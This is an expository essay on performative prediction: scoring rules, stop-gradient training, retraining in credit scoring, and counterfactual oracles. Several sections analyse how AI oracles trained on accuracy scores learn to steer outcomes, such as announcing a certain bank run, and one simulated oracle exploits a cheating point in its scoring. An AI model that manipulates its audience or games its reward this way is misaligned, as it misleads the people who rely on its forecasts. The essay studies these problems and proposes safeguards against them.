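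How well this applies to real audiences depends on whether they react smoothly to changes in the forecast. Many people probably don't distinguish a forecast of 31% from one of 32%. In the mayor's town, all that mattered was whether the newspaper called her seat safe. The response curve of an audience like that consists of flat stretches and jumps. On a flat stretch, the influence term is zero and a correct forecast scores better than any nearby one, although the forecaster might score higher still with a forecast that pushes the audience over a jump.

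### How large the error can be

The more useful results bound the error in a score-optimal report. Let L be the steepest slope of the response curve, in either direction. For a yes-or-no event, the report can differ from the resulting chance by at most L/2 under squared error and about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. If L is less than 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report's distance from it is at most the corresponding bound divided by 1 − L.

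Suppose L is 0.2, so raising the announcement by ten points raises the actual chance by two, and the fixed point is 87.5%. Under squared error, the forecaster announces 100% and the event happens 90% of the time. She misses by ten points, which is the limit of L/2. Under the logarithmic rule, she announces about 92% and the event happens 88.4% of the time, so she misses by less than four points. A client who must choose between the two standard rules and worries about the worst case would probably do better with the logarithmic one.

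These limits are nearly useless for the bank. The curve's steepest slope is about 1.245, so the squared-error limit is 62 points, while the actual miss is 5.4. Depositors are harmed because the forecaster announced 100% when it could have announced 10% and been exactly right, not because of the size of the miss. A reader who sees the 100% forecast is misled by only 5.4 points, and she is right to hurry to the bank.

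Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated cases with two outcomes and straight-line response functions. The worst errors matched the theoretical limits for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the worst error shrank again, because the outcome's probability then follows her announcement so closely that nearly any forecast she makes turns out accurate.

They then generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts over five outcomes. They stopped the search for the best report in 52 cases where it was still running after two minutes, which left 948. They measured inaccuracy as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the actual ones. It averaged 0.100, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Half of the runs were above 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance from the fixed point was larger,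 at 0.152.

The position of the fixed point predicted the inaccuracy somewhat better than the strength of the forecaster's influence did (correlations of 0.41 and 0.31). Forecasters erred most when the fixed point was far from a uniform distribution over the five outcomes.

In these simulations, each outcome the forecaster could announce as certain leads to its own random set of probabilities, unrelated to the others. Few forecasters have that much power over what they predict, so the 0.100 shouldn't be read as an estimate for real forecasts. The paper calls the setting a toy, and the simulations are more convincing as evidence that errors of several points can occur without a specially constructed case.

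### A repair for two outcomes

For a yes-or-no event, a carefully chosen rule can keep the error as small as the client likes. Every proper rule has its own bowl-shaped curve G(p), the expected score of a correct forecast p. Write g(p) for the slope of G and g′(p) for the rate at which that slope changes. The relation for an interior score-optimal report then becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

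The client can't change f′, which depends on the audience, but can choose a scoring rule that makes g/g′ small. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, with g(p) = e^(Kp). Its derivative is g′(p) = Ke^(Kp), so g/g′ is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point in the bank example, the client needs a K of about 124.5.

Under such a rule, the penalty for a small misstatement depends heavily on the true chance. With K at 124.5, it is about a billion times larger when the true chance is two thirds than when it is one half. The newspaper would have to pay a human forecaster a fortune for precision near two thirds and almost nothing for precision near one half. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to be precise near two thirds and careless near one half. The paper proves that every rule offering this kind of guarantee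 has the same defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the client asks for more precision or the forecaster gains influence. The disparity remains even if the rule only has to cover chances between a quarter and three quarters.

The exponential rule also favours one of the fixed points. Its curve G rises, so among correct forecasts it pays the most for the highest. If p is the chance of a run, the forecaster announces about 91.3%, and the run is then 90.8% likely. If the client had instead defined p as the chance of no run, the same rule would lead her to announce a 9.5% chance of a run, and the actual chance would be 9.8%. She is accurate to within half a percentage point in both versions, but whoever chose the definition of p also decided what probably happens to the bank. Along with a rule for scoring forecasts, the client has adopted a separate rule for choosing among fixed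 points, perhaps without noticing.

Even this repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the forecaster gives probabilities that the bank will fail, find a buyer or survive alone. Each forecast is a point in a triangle, and contour lines connect the points where correct forecasts earn the same score. The research paper constructs an audience that reacts whenever she moves her report along a contour, shifting the actual probabilities to a point where a correct forecast would score higher. This shift raises her score, but misstating the probabilities lowers it.

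A client would want the misstatement to cost her enough pay to deter her. But how much she loses by moving along a contour, relative to what she gains by climbing, depends on how sharply the contour bends. A contour that surrounds the middle of the triangle can't bend sharply along its whole length, so somewhere on it misreporting costs her little. Since every proper rule has such contours, none can guarantee errors below a certain floor, and when the forecast's influence is weak, this floor rises in proportion to L.

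The proof establishes a floor of only about 1.3% of L when influence is weak. The theorem rules out a perfect scoring rule, but a client might still find a rule that is good enough for forecasts with little influence, though the proof doesn't supply one.

### Correct forecasts and good ones

These results count as failures only if the fixed-point report is the standard. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this standard because listeners can plan by it. They object to any incentive to do something other than predict honestly, even where the resulting forecasts are nearly accurate. A forecaster who prefers predictable events has such an incentive.

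For very capable AI oracles, however, they would ideally want a system that doesn't consider how to influence the world at all. Failing that, they would want it to choose good fixed points over bad ones, if good ones exist. They suggest that a system known to report fixed points would still be useful, because people could consult it only on questions whose only fixed point is desirable.

The bank doesn't meet that condition. When the correct forecast is 90%, a single depositor is better off reading it than a false assurance of 10%. But if all the readers see 10%, that forecast is also true, and they keep their bank. The fixed-point standard protects each reader from being misinformed, but when several forecasts would come true if published, it doesn't determine which outcome the newspaper brings about. This didn't matter in the water town, because the curve sloped down and could cross the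 diagonal only once. It matters when forecasts are self-fulfilling, because a curve can cross more than once only if it slopes steeply upwards.

### Training that ignores its own influence

If the influence term is what spoils the forecast, one remedy is to delete it. A developer usually trains an AI system by calculating how its score would change with a small change in its output and then adjusting it in the direction that improves the score. Machine-learning software has an operation, called a stop-gradient, that tells this calculation to treat some quantity as fixed. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, examine what happens if the developer applies it to the chance of the event. The slope of the expected squared error then shrinks from

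2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p) to 2(p − f(p)),

which is zero only when the forecast is correct. If training settles down strictly between 0% and 100%, it has settled on a fixed point.

They also describe this as a game between two parts of a forecaster. One part chooses the announcement to match the other's belief, and the other adjusts its belief to the announcement. If both move at the same time, they can settle only at a fixed point. If the announcing part moves first and anticipates how the belief will respond, it chooses the score-optimal report instead.

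Many ordinary training methods behave this way without anyone planning it. Suppose the system announces p, sees whether a run happens, and then moves its forecast towards whatever would have scored better on that outcome. The outcome is already settled when the system adjusts, so on average the adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p and contains no influence term. If the system instead tries many announcements, records the score after each one, and repeats the most successful, it will learn that announcing 100% scores highest. Both methods use the same scoring rule and the same bank, and the developer may not realize how much the choice between them affects the forecast.

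When training begins at a forecast of 55%, the two systems move in opposite directions. The actual chance of a run at that forecast is 53.8%, so a system trained with a stop-gradient lowers its forecast. This lowers the chance further, and the forecast keeps falling until it reaches 10%. A system that follows the full slope climbs to 100%, because it gains more from making a run more predictable than it would from lowering its forecast to be slightly more accurate.

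A stop-gradient doesn't ensure that the system reaches the good fixed point. Small adjustments lead away from the fixed point at 60%, so the result depends on which side of it training starts. If training had begun at 65%, the same method would have ended at 90%. Treutlein and Hudson consider this dependence on accidents of starting point and procedure an advantage, because the system isn't selecting a fixed point to serve a goal of its own. This is limited comfort for the depositors. A developer who knows the curve can start training below 60%, but could also have picked 10% directly.

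The influence term can return in other ways. If a company compares several training methods and keeps the one whose systems earn the highest total score, the comparison favours methods that produce steering, even if each system was trained with a stop-gradient. A trained system may also pursue some other objective when it is asked questions unlike those in its training. Treutlein and Hudson warn that searching for a fixed point can itself have bad consequences, so they consider an oracle safest when it predicts only things it can't influence.

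### Regret and small traders

Another remedy is to compare the forecaster with an adviser who hears each forecast before the event and knows the chance it has created, but not the outcome. Her regret is the amount by which the adviser's total score exceeds hers when both are scored on the events that her announcements brought about. If she announces 90%, the adviser can do no better than to say 90% too, so her average regret is zero. If she announces 100%, the chance becomes 94.6%, so the adviser says 94.6% and has an expected error of about 0.051, compared with her 0.054. Steering gives her no advantage over the adviser, because any event she makes more predictable also becomes more predictable for the adviser.

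Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under some continuity conditions, the forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average gap between her forecasts and the resulting chances does. Her forecasts may still alternate between 10% and 90% forever. The result also depends on scoring the adviser on the events that the forecaster caused. If the adviser is instead scored on what would have happened after the adviser's own announcement, avoiding regret leads the forecaster back to the score-optimal report.

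The bank example shows a practical weakness, because announcing 100% produces regret of only about 0.003 a round, the square of the 5.4-point miss. Telling that regret apart from luck would take a long record.

A market can weaken the incentive by dividing up the influence. In the paper's model, each trader is scored on the probability she submits, and the published forecast is the average of these probabilities, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. A trader with 1% of the capital has a hundredth of a single forecaster's influence. Under squared error, she could miss the resulting chance of a run by at most about 0.6 percentage points. If every trader is that small, their average is close to a fixed point.

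If one trader is large, the published average may be worse than the small traders' own submissions. Readers might then prefer to follow the small traders, but if everyone did, depositors would react to those submissions instead of the average, which the model doesn't cover. The model also assumes that traders care only about their scores. A trader who had bet heavily against the bank's shares would have a reason to push the forecast up and accept a worse score. A market of small traders can also settle near 90% as well as near 10%.

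### Paying a salary and auditing

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds the threat of an audit. The event has chance q before anyone makes a forecast. The expert announces p, and her expected penalty grows with the distance between p and q. Chan considers two ways the announcement might change the chance. In the drift model, the chance moves a fraction α of the way from q towards the announcement. In the reversion model, a confident announcement in either direction pulls the chance back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate everyone expects to win don't bother to vote.

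Adding an audit to a strictly proper rule reduces the misstatement but never removes it, unless the original chance happens to be 0%, 50% or 100%. With drift, squared error and a penalty of ½k(p − q)², the expert's best announcement is

p = q + α(2q − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

as long as k is greater than 4α − 2 and the result lies between 0% and 100%. Take an original chance of 70% and α = 0.25. Without an audit she announces 80%, and the event then has a chance of 72.5%. A penalty with k = 2 brings her down to 73.3%, and one with k = 10 to 70.9%. At q the penalty is zero and barely grows with the first small step away, while the gain from steering begins at once, so some misstatement always pays.

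Chan's solution is to pay the expert a fixed salary instead of paying her for accuracy. Steering the outcome then earns her nothing, and she minimizes her expected penalty by announcing q. The salary gives her a reason to take the job, and the audit keeps her from misreporting.

These audits enforce a counterfactual report, the original chance. In the drift model this is also a fixed point, because announcing it leaves the chance unchanged. In the reversion model it usually isn't. If the original chance is 80%, announcing 80% lowers it to 69.2%, and the only correct public forecast is about 73.4%. An expert who published 73.4% would owe the auditor a penalty, even though anyone who planned by her forecast would be well served.

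An auditor also has to know something about q. Chan acknowledges that the penalty assumes this and that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. With a human expert, investigators can obtain documents and find out what she believed before she published. It is less clear how anyone would do this with an algorithm, or what it would mean to penalize one.

Someone who wanted fixed-point reports could keep the salary and change the audit to penalize the gap between the announced probabilities and how often the events then occurred. This audit would need many similar cases, and bank runs are rare. It would also leave the newspaper's forecaster indifferent between reporting 10%, 60% and 90%, since all three would pass.

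## Credit scoring and a model retrained on its own effects

A lender scores thousands of applicants and later sees which of them default. The scores usually come from a statistical model, a formula that estimates an applicant's chance of default from income, debts and payment history. When the scores become less accurate, the lender retrains the model by refitting its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the formula, to recent records. If the scores have changed how borrowers behave, those records include the model's own effects.

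Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues begin with the problem that a bank charges an applicant more interest if it thinks she is risky, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this from a second effect, in which applicants find out which features the model uses and change them, for example by altering their payment patterns. Only the first effect makes the score a performative forecast in the strict sense. The second may leave everyone's chance of repaying unchanged, but it changes how the figures on the application relate to that chance. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the lender might deal with the first effect by predicting default separately for each interest rate, which is a conditional forecast. They consider the second harder to fix.

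The framework covers both effects with a distribution map, D. Write θ for the model's parameters and z for one record, consisting of an applicant's features and whether she defaulted. D(θ) is the distribution of records that the lender will see once it uses model θ. It does the job that the response function f(p) did for a single forecast, but it describes a whole population. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on record z, and the average loss of a model on the records it brings about is its performative risk:

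PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In this notation, a model θ_O is performatively optimal if it makes PR(θ) as small as possible. A model θ_S is performatively stable if it minimizes

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S).

Here the records stay fixed while the lender tries out other models on them.

### Two kinds of borrower

We can turn the paper's biased coin, whose bias shifts towards the forecast, into a lender with two kinds of applicant. Half have a missed payment on file and half don't. If scores had no effect, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. (These rates are far too high for most lenders, but they keep the arithmetic short.) The model gives the first group a score of 50% plus θ and the second a score of 50% minus θ. Each ten points by which a score departs from 50% moves the actual chance of default two points in the same direction. The first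 group's chance is therefore

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ,

where the first 0.2 is the baseline effect of the missed payment and the second is the strength of the feedback.

The model has θ = 0.20 when it is fitted to data without feedback. A stable model has to match the records it produces, so θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. The optimal model under squared error minimizes the performative risk, 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², and has θ = 0.333.

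| Model | θ | Score and actual rate, missed payment | Score and actual rate, clean record | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted without feedback | 0.20 | 70%, then 74% | 30%, then 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75%, then 75% | 25%, then 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3%, then 76.7% | 16.7%, then 23.3% | 0.1833 |

The rows correspond to the counterfactual, fixed-point and score-optimal reports. With a baseline effect μ and feedback ε, the three parameters are μ, μ/(1 − ε) and μ/(1 − 2ε). The score-optimal model overstates the first group's risk by 6.7 points and understates the second group's by the same amount. As in the water town, the misstatement improves the model's predictive score because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Here it also makes borrowers with a missed payment default more often.

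The stable and optimal forecasts differ only if the forecast changes how predictable the outcome is. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a travel-time forecast with no such gap. Suppose a trip usually takes 30 minutes in the sun and ten more in the rain, and each minute the forecast adds to the usual 30 keeps enough drivers off the road to shorten the trip by a quarter of a minute. The stable forecast for a rainy day is 38 minutes. The trip then takes 38 minutes, so no other forecast could be more accurate. With random delays, the stable forecast would still be optimal as long as the spread of the delays didn't depend on the forecast. For a yes-or-no event such as default, moving the probability also changes the spread, except at 50%.

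### Where the correspondence is loose

The counterfactual report is the weakest match here. In the coin example, feedback vanishes if every applicant gets a score of 50%, so θ = 0.20 is correct in that case. As with the water utility's silence, the counterfactual report depends on what would replace the scores. Loan officers might go by instinct, or the lender might charge everyone the same high rate or make no loans, in which case nobody would default.

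A stable model is also not always a fixed-point report, because it only has to beat the other models the lender is willing to consider. If the lender insisted on one score for everybody, 50% would be stable because half of all borrowers would default, but it would be 20 points off for each of them. A stable model can also be wrong because of the loss used to train it. Under absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule, the best score for anyone more likely than not to default is 100%, so the stable model gives the first group a score of 100% even though only 80% of them then default. Stable and fixed-point reports coincide when the loss is strictly proper and the model is flexible enough to give each kind of applicant the right score.

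### Retraining, round by round

Suppose the lender starts with the model fitted without feedback. The lender gives the first group a score of 70%, sees 74% of them default, and refits the model. The new score of 74% leads to a default rate of 74.8%, which becomes the next score, and the one after that is 74.96%. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable score of 75% by 0.2, the strength of the feedback, so the distance shrinks from 5 points to 1, then to 0.2, then to 0.04.

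If the lender had started from the optimal score of 83.3%, the first retraining would lower it to 76.7% and the second to 75.3%, so the lender would have to stop retraining to keep the optimal model.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove a general version, which depends on three quantities.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the records change. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the records they bring about differ by at most εd, measured by the average distance one would have to move records to turn one set into the other.
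- The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the records change.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have as the parameters vary.

Suppose two models are a distance d apart and each is retrained on the records produced under its own use. The two sets of records differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most βεd. Since the curvature of the loss is at least γ, the new best-fitting parameters are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining therefore brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

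If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail. For example, if the loss has no curvature, the parameters can jump back and forth between the two ends of the permitted range, however weak the feedback. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same limit, γ/β, for a lender that adjusts its parameters slightly towards a better fit instead of refitting them completely.

The lender can't do much about ε, but it can raise γ by adding a penalty on large parameters. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) also obtains its convergence guarantee through a parameter that the user controls. A penalty would make retraining settle faster, but the scores would be less honest. If the lender in the example adds 0.5θ² to its squared error, the stable θ falls to about 0.154. The first group then gets a score of 65.4%, but 73.1% of them default, so everyone could see that the score was wrong.

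### How far the stable model is from the optimal one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also prove that any stable model and any optimal model lie within

2Lε/γ

of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a record changes. The reasoning is short. On the stable model's own records, a model at distance d does worse by at least γd²/2. The change in the records that it causes can win back at most Lεd. An optimal model has to at least break even, so d can't exceed 2Lε/γ.

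For the two kinds of borrower, the bound is 0.2 if scores must stay between 0% and 100%, and the actual distance is 0.083. The lender could therefore be sure, without searching for the optimal model, that its stable score of 75% was within 20 points of the optimal one, though a gap that large could still affect the interest borrowers pay.

### A simulation on credit data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining on more realistic records, using 18,357 borrowers from a public credit-scoring dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. The lender uses ten features to predict default with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants can change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they hold. Each applicant shifts each of these three by ε times the model's weight on it,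 in whichever direction lowers her predicted risk of default.

Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one at low sensitivity, but the parameters oscillated at high sensitivity.

Of the sensitivities the researchers tried for full retraining, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition for convergence. At that value, applicants barely game the system: the features have a standard deviation of 1, and an applicant facing a weight of 1 moves the feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation. None of the values met the condition the paper had at the time for the nudging method, yet the method still converged at the smaller ones. Meeting the condition guarantees convergence, but a lender that doesn't meet it can't infer much about whether its own retraining will converge.

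The simulation combines real records with simulated reactions. It keeps each borrower's outcome as it was in the data, so nobody defaults because of a high score. It tests only what happens when applicants change their features, and leaves out the self-fulfilling interest rate described at the start of the paper.

The framework also makes the simplifying assumption that using the same model in two different years produces the same distribution of records. I expect this assumption to fail for lending in particular, because a borrower who defaulted under last year's interest rate has a default on her file this year.

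### When the stable model is the worst one

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a lender who retrains until the model settles can end up with the worst model available, although the distance bound suggests it will be close to the best. This can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where retraining still converges.

Their proof uses an abstract formula, but squared error and a single group of borrowers are enough to show the effect. Suppose that after a score p the chance of default is

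f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The only fixed point is 50%. The expected squared error is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. A lender that starts with a score of 90% and retrains gets the following results.

| Round | Score | Actual default rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 2 | 82% | 75.6% | 0.189 |
| 3 | 75.6% | 70.5% | 0.211 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 66.4% | 0.225 |
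| Limit | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Each refit appears to reduce the error when it is made. On the records from the first round, a score of 82% has an expected error of 0.148, down from 0.154. Once the lender uses that score, borrowers react and the error rises to 0.189. The distance bound doesn't help detect this, because here it allows a gap of 80 points and no score can be more than 50 points from 50%.

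Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people repeat their ideas to those who already agree and so find them confirmed. In their example, the gap between the stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large. With squared error and a yes-or-no event, the gap cannot exceed 0.25, because a correct forecast never has an expected error above that.

They propose that the lender instead estimate how people respond to different models, then choose the model that does best given those responses. If ε is below γ/(2β) and the responses meet a further condition, the performative risk has only one local minimum, which the lender can find by ordinary methods. Whether or not these conditions hold, the lender has to try out models it doesn't intend to keep.

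The 50% score is the worst by squared error, but it is the only calibrated score, and a borrower can plan by it. Scores of 0% and 100% tie for the lowest expected squared error, 0.1, although a score of 0% leads to a default rate of 10% and a score of 100% leads to a rate of 90%.

### What the loss rewards

A lender that cared only about defaults could replace squared error with a loss of 1 for each default and 0 for each repayment. The only optimal score for this group would then be 0%.

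In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo propose training a single predictor that works with many loss functions, so that none has to be fixed in advance. It estimates each person's chance of the outcome under each available decision. Suppose a lender can offer an applicant one of three interest rates on a secured loan and loses 20% of the loan if she defaults. With invented numbers, the estimates might look like this.

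| Interest rate | Chance of default | Squared error of a correct forecast | Expected profit per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.24 | −$2 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.25 | $5 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.21 | $1 |

A lender that wants few defaults should charge 10%, one that wants profit should charge 30%, and one that wants to be accurate should charge 50%. All three can use the same column of probabilities without retraining the model.

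Learning every probability exactly may be impossible, and Kim and Perdomo don't require it. They call a predictor a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss on an agreed list, the decisions it recommends do nearly as well as the best rule in some comparison class. They prove that such predictors exist and needn't be much more complicated than the losses and rules, however complicated the true probabilities are. The list may include conflicting losses, such as one that rewards defaults and one that rewards repayments.

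The result holds however strongly decisions affect outcomes, so it needs no limit on ε, but it requires records of randomly assigned decisions. Our lender would have to charge some applicants 50% solely to learn what happens. The method also assumes that decisions affect outcomes but not applicants' features, so it does not cover the gaming in the credit simulation.

An omnipredictor lets the user of the forecast, rather than the person who trained the model, choose the objective. In lending, the user is the lender, and the borrower's interests count only if the lender picks a loss function that includes them. But separating the probabilities from the objective makes that choice visible, so a lender that charges 50% interest can't claim that the model required it.

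### Cut-offs and mixtures of models

Retraining converges only if small changes in a model have small effects, but lenders often approve or refuse applicants at a cut-off, where a small change in the score can have a large effect. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite earlier research on a system in use in Wisconsin public schools, which found that students' chances of graduating jumped at the predicted risk level where schools step in. We can't infer from this how large the jumps are in lending.

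A jump in the response can rule out a stable model, just as it ruled out a correct forecast of the mayor's vote. In an extreme case, a lender sends a debt adviser to every borrower with a score above 50%, and those borrowers always repay while the rest always default. If the lender retrains on the latest records, its scores will alternate between 0% and 100% forever. Even when the response is smooth and a stable model exists, finding it can be impractical. Farina and Perdomo report a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that once ε is sufficiently far above γ/β, the search belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

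Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the lender choose at random among several models, much as Perdomo's forecaster chose among several numbers. A learning method has no regret if its average loss eventually comes close to that of the single model that would have done best on the same records in hindsight. They prove that if the lender picks at random from all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is close to stable, however borrowers respond.

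Retraining on all past records, instead of only the latest, can stop the scores from swinging from one end to the other. In the debt-adviser example, a lender that starts with a score of 0% and then always announces the average default rate so far will announce 100%, 50%, 66.7%, 50%, 60%, 50% and 57.1%. The scores settle around the cut-off.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, then reduced the number of models a lender has to try on real applicants. For a model with d parameters and a tolerated error of δ, the lender needs roughly d × ln(1/δ) trials. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 46, compared with about 10,000 under the earlier paper's general guarantee and about 100 under its guarantee for squared error. These figures omit constants and smaller factors that could change them considerably. The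 paper also shows that when ε is at most γ/β, the lender can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model, so it doesn't need to randomize.

These results make stability much easier to reach, but they don't answer Miller and colleagues, and they weaken the link between stability and the fixed-point report. In the group whose chance of default is 0.1 + 0.8p, a lender could toss a coin between scores of 0% and 100%. Each score would miss the resulting chance of default by ten points, so the borrower would be told something false either way. The mixture still counts as stable under the earlier paper's definition, because its expected error is 0.1, while the best single score for the pooled records, 50%, has an error of 0.25. The later paper uses a somewhat stricter definition.

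## The counterfactual oracle

The lender's records cover only borrowers it had already scored, so they don't show how those borrowers would have behaved without a score. To find out, the lender could withhold a few scores at random and wait to see who defaults. Armstrong and O'Rourke turn this idea into a rule for an AI oracle. The client occasionally, at random, erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle earns a score only on those occasions. It therefore does best by predicting what will happen if no one reads its answer.

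That prediction is the counterfactual report. The water utility's records had no cases without an announcement, and erasing some answers creates them. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the rule mainly to protect against very capable systems that might manipulate their readers, but it would work the same way for a human forecaster who accepted the contract.

### Scoring the unread answers

A round goes as follows.

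1. The client asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw, which the answer can't affect, decides whether to erase it.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its round ends. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F and applies a proper scoring rule S.

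Let I be 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

The expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. The answer can't change the probability, because the draw is random. After an erasure, it can't change F either, because nobody has read it. This is the condition under which proper scoring rules work, so the best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. An answer earns nothing when people read it, however much it changes F.

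Suppose the water utility erases one forecast in ten, and that the chance of a shortage with no forecast is 60%. The oracle's expected penalty under squared error is then

0.1 × [(p − 0.6)² + 0.24],

which is smallest at p = 60%. The response function f(p) doesn't appear in the formula, so the influence term that pulled earlier forecasters away from the truth is gone. Erasing one forecast in a hundred would shrink the penalty but leave the best answer where it is.

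If the bank's depositors stay calm when a forecast is missing, an oracle scored only on erased forecasts reports the counterfactual 8.1% chance of a run instead of announcing that a run is certain.

### Armstrong's simulation

Armstrong later compared the design with three others in a simulation. In every turn, an oracle predicts a number x between −5 and 5. The outcome comes from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the prediction:

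- f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1,
- f(x) = x + 1 for x between −1 and 1,
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x above 1.

The fixed points are −2 and 4. The standard deviation of the outcomes also depends on the prediction. It is zero for predictions up to −2.5, 1 for predictions between −2.5 and 1, and equal to the prediction itself above 1. A prediction of 4 is right on average because it is a fixed point, but the outcomes then have a standard deviation of 4, so the expected squared error is 16.

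One oracle took no account of its own influence. It began with a random prediction and then predicted the average of all outcomes so far, like a lender that refits its model to all past records. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. It settled at 4 in 69.3% of the runs and got stuck at the lower limit of −5 in the remaining 30.7%. This split is about what one would expect, because repeated correction moves the prediction away from the fixed point at −2, and 70% of the possible starting points lie above it. The oracle's errors were smaller while it was learning than after it settled, as with the lender whose model got worse with every refit.

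A second oracle looked for the prediction with the lowest average error. It tried each of the 11 whole numbers it could predict during the first 1,000 turns, then repeated the best one. It chose −2 in 50.3% of the runs and −3 in 49.7%. The two tie because −2 is right on average but the outcome has a variance of 1, while −3 always produces −4 and so is always off by 1. Armstrong then allowed 101 predictions in steps of 0.1. This version found −2.5, with an error of only 0.25, but it settled on 2.5, where he had set the error to zero to represent cheating the scoring system.

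In one turn in ten, an erasure replaced the counterfactual oracle's published prediction with 0. The oracle averaged outcomes in the same way as the one that ignored its own influence, but used only the erased turns. Since f(0) = 1, its prediction converged to 1.

| Oracle | Final prediction | Average outcome if people read it | Expected squared error if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence, 69.3% of runs | 4 | 4 | 16 |
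| Ignores its influence, 30.7% of runs | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| Best score among 11 options, 50.3% of runs | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Best score among 11 options, 49.7% of runs | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The oracle's prediction of 1 is correct for a turn with an erasure, but when people read it, the outcome averages 2. The prediction also depends on the value that replaces it in an erasure. If erasures had published −1 instead of 0, the oracle would have converged to 0.

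### Usefulness to readers

The counterfactual answer may not help the person who reads it. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that once she has read the answer, the premise that she never learns it is false, so the answer describes a situation she is no longer in. The error grows with the forecast's effect on the outcome. If the chance of a shortage is 0.6 − bp, where p is the announced probability, an announcement of 60% is wrong by 60b percentage points, which is 6 points when b = 0.1 and 30 points when b = 0.5. When b is close to zero, the answer is nearly right, but the client has little need for the erasures.

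Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same gap in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody sees a prediction, these profits range from 0 to 25. If people do see one, a company earns 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a prediction of 6, and its fixed-point report would be 10.5. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error went to zero on those but not on the predictions people read. From the formula, those predictions should end up too low by 30% of each company's original profit, or 7.5 for the most profitable company.

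One reply is to choose questions for which the unread world contains what the client wants to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. In *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong concedes that the answer is "about another world, that we don't inhabit", but gives an example of how to use it. A funder wants to know which of a million research projects to support. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if the answer is erased, funding both for a year and comparing them. The oracle then predicts which team would beat the others most consistently. If the funder reads the answer and supports that team, the comparison may never take place, but the answer is still useful because it predicts how the team would have done in one.

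An entry in the same contest goes further and has the client ask for the best posts that will appear on a research forum over some future period if nobody sees the oracle's answer. Once people read the predicted posts, the forum probably won't match the prediction, because nobody needs to write those posts again. The posts are just as valuable, since the client wanted the ideas, not an accurate forecast.

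This reply works for questions about talent, treatments or ideas, where the truth is much the same whether or not anyone reads the answer. It doesn't help the depositor, who wants to know whether there will be a run now that everyone has seen the newspaper. She could correct the figure herself if she knew how other readers react, but then she would have to do the fixed-point calculation that the oracle avoided. The oracle's figure is more useful to an official deciding whether to intervene, who can read it much like an epidemiologist's projection of what happens if nobody acts. But even the official may do better with the conditional forecasts of Boeken and colleagues, which give one figure for each response and don't require throwing answers away.

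Heitzig's own proposal is that the oracle report a set of probabilities. Whichever part of the set readers adopt and act on, the resulting probability must lie in the set. Each value in the set must also be one that would result from readers adopting some part of it. Several sets may meet both conditions, so the oracle reports the smallest, which always exists. This leaves the oracle no choice among fixed points.

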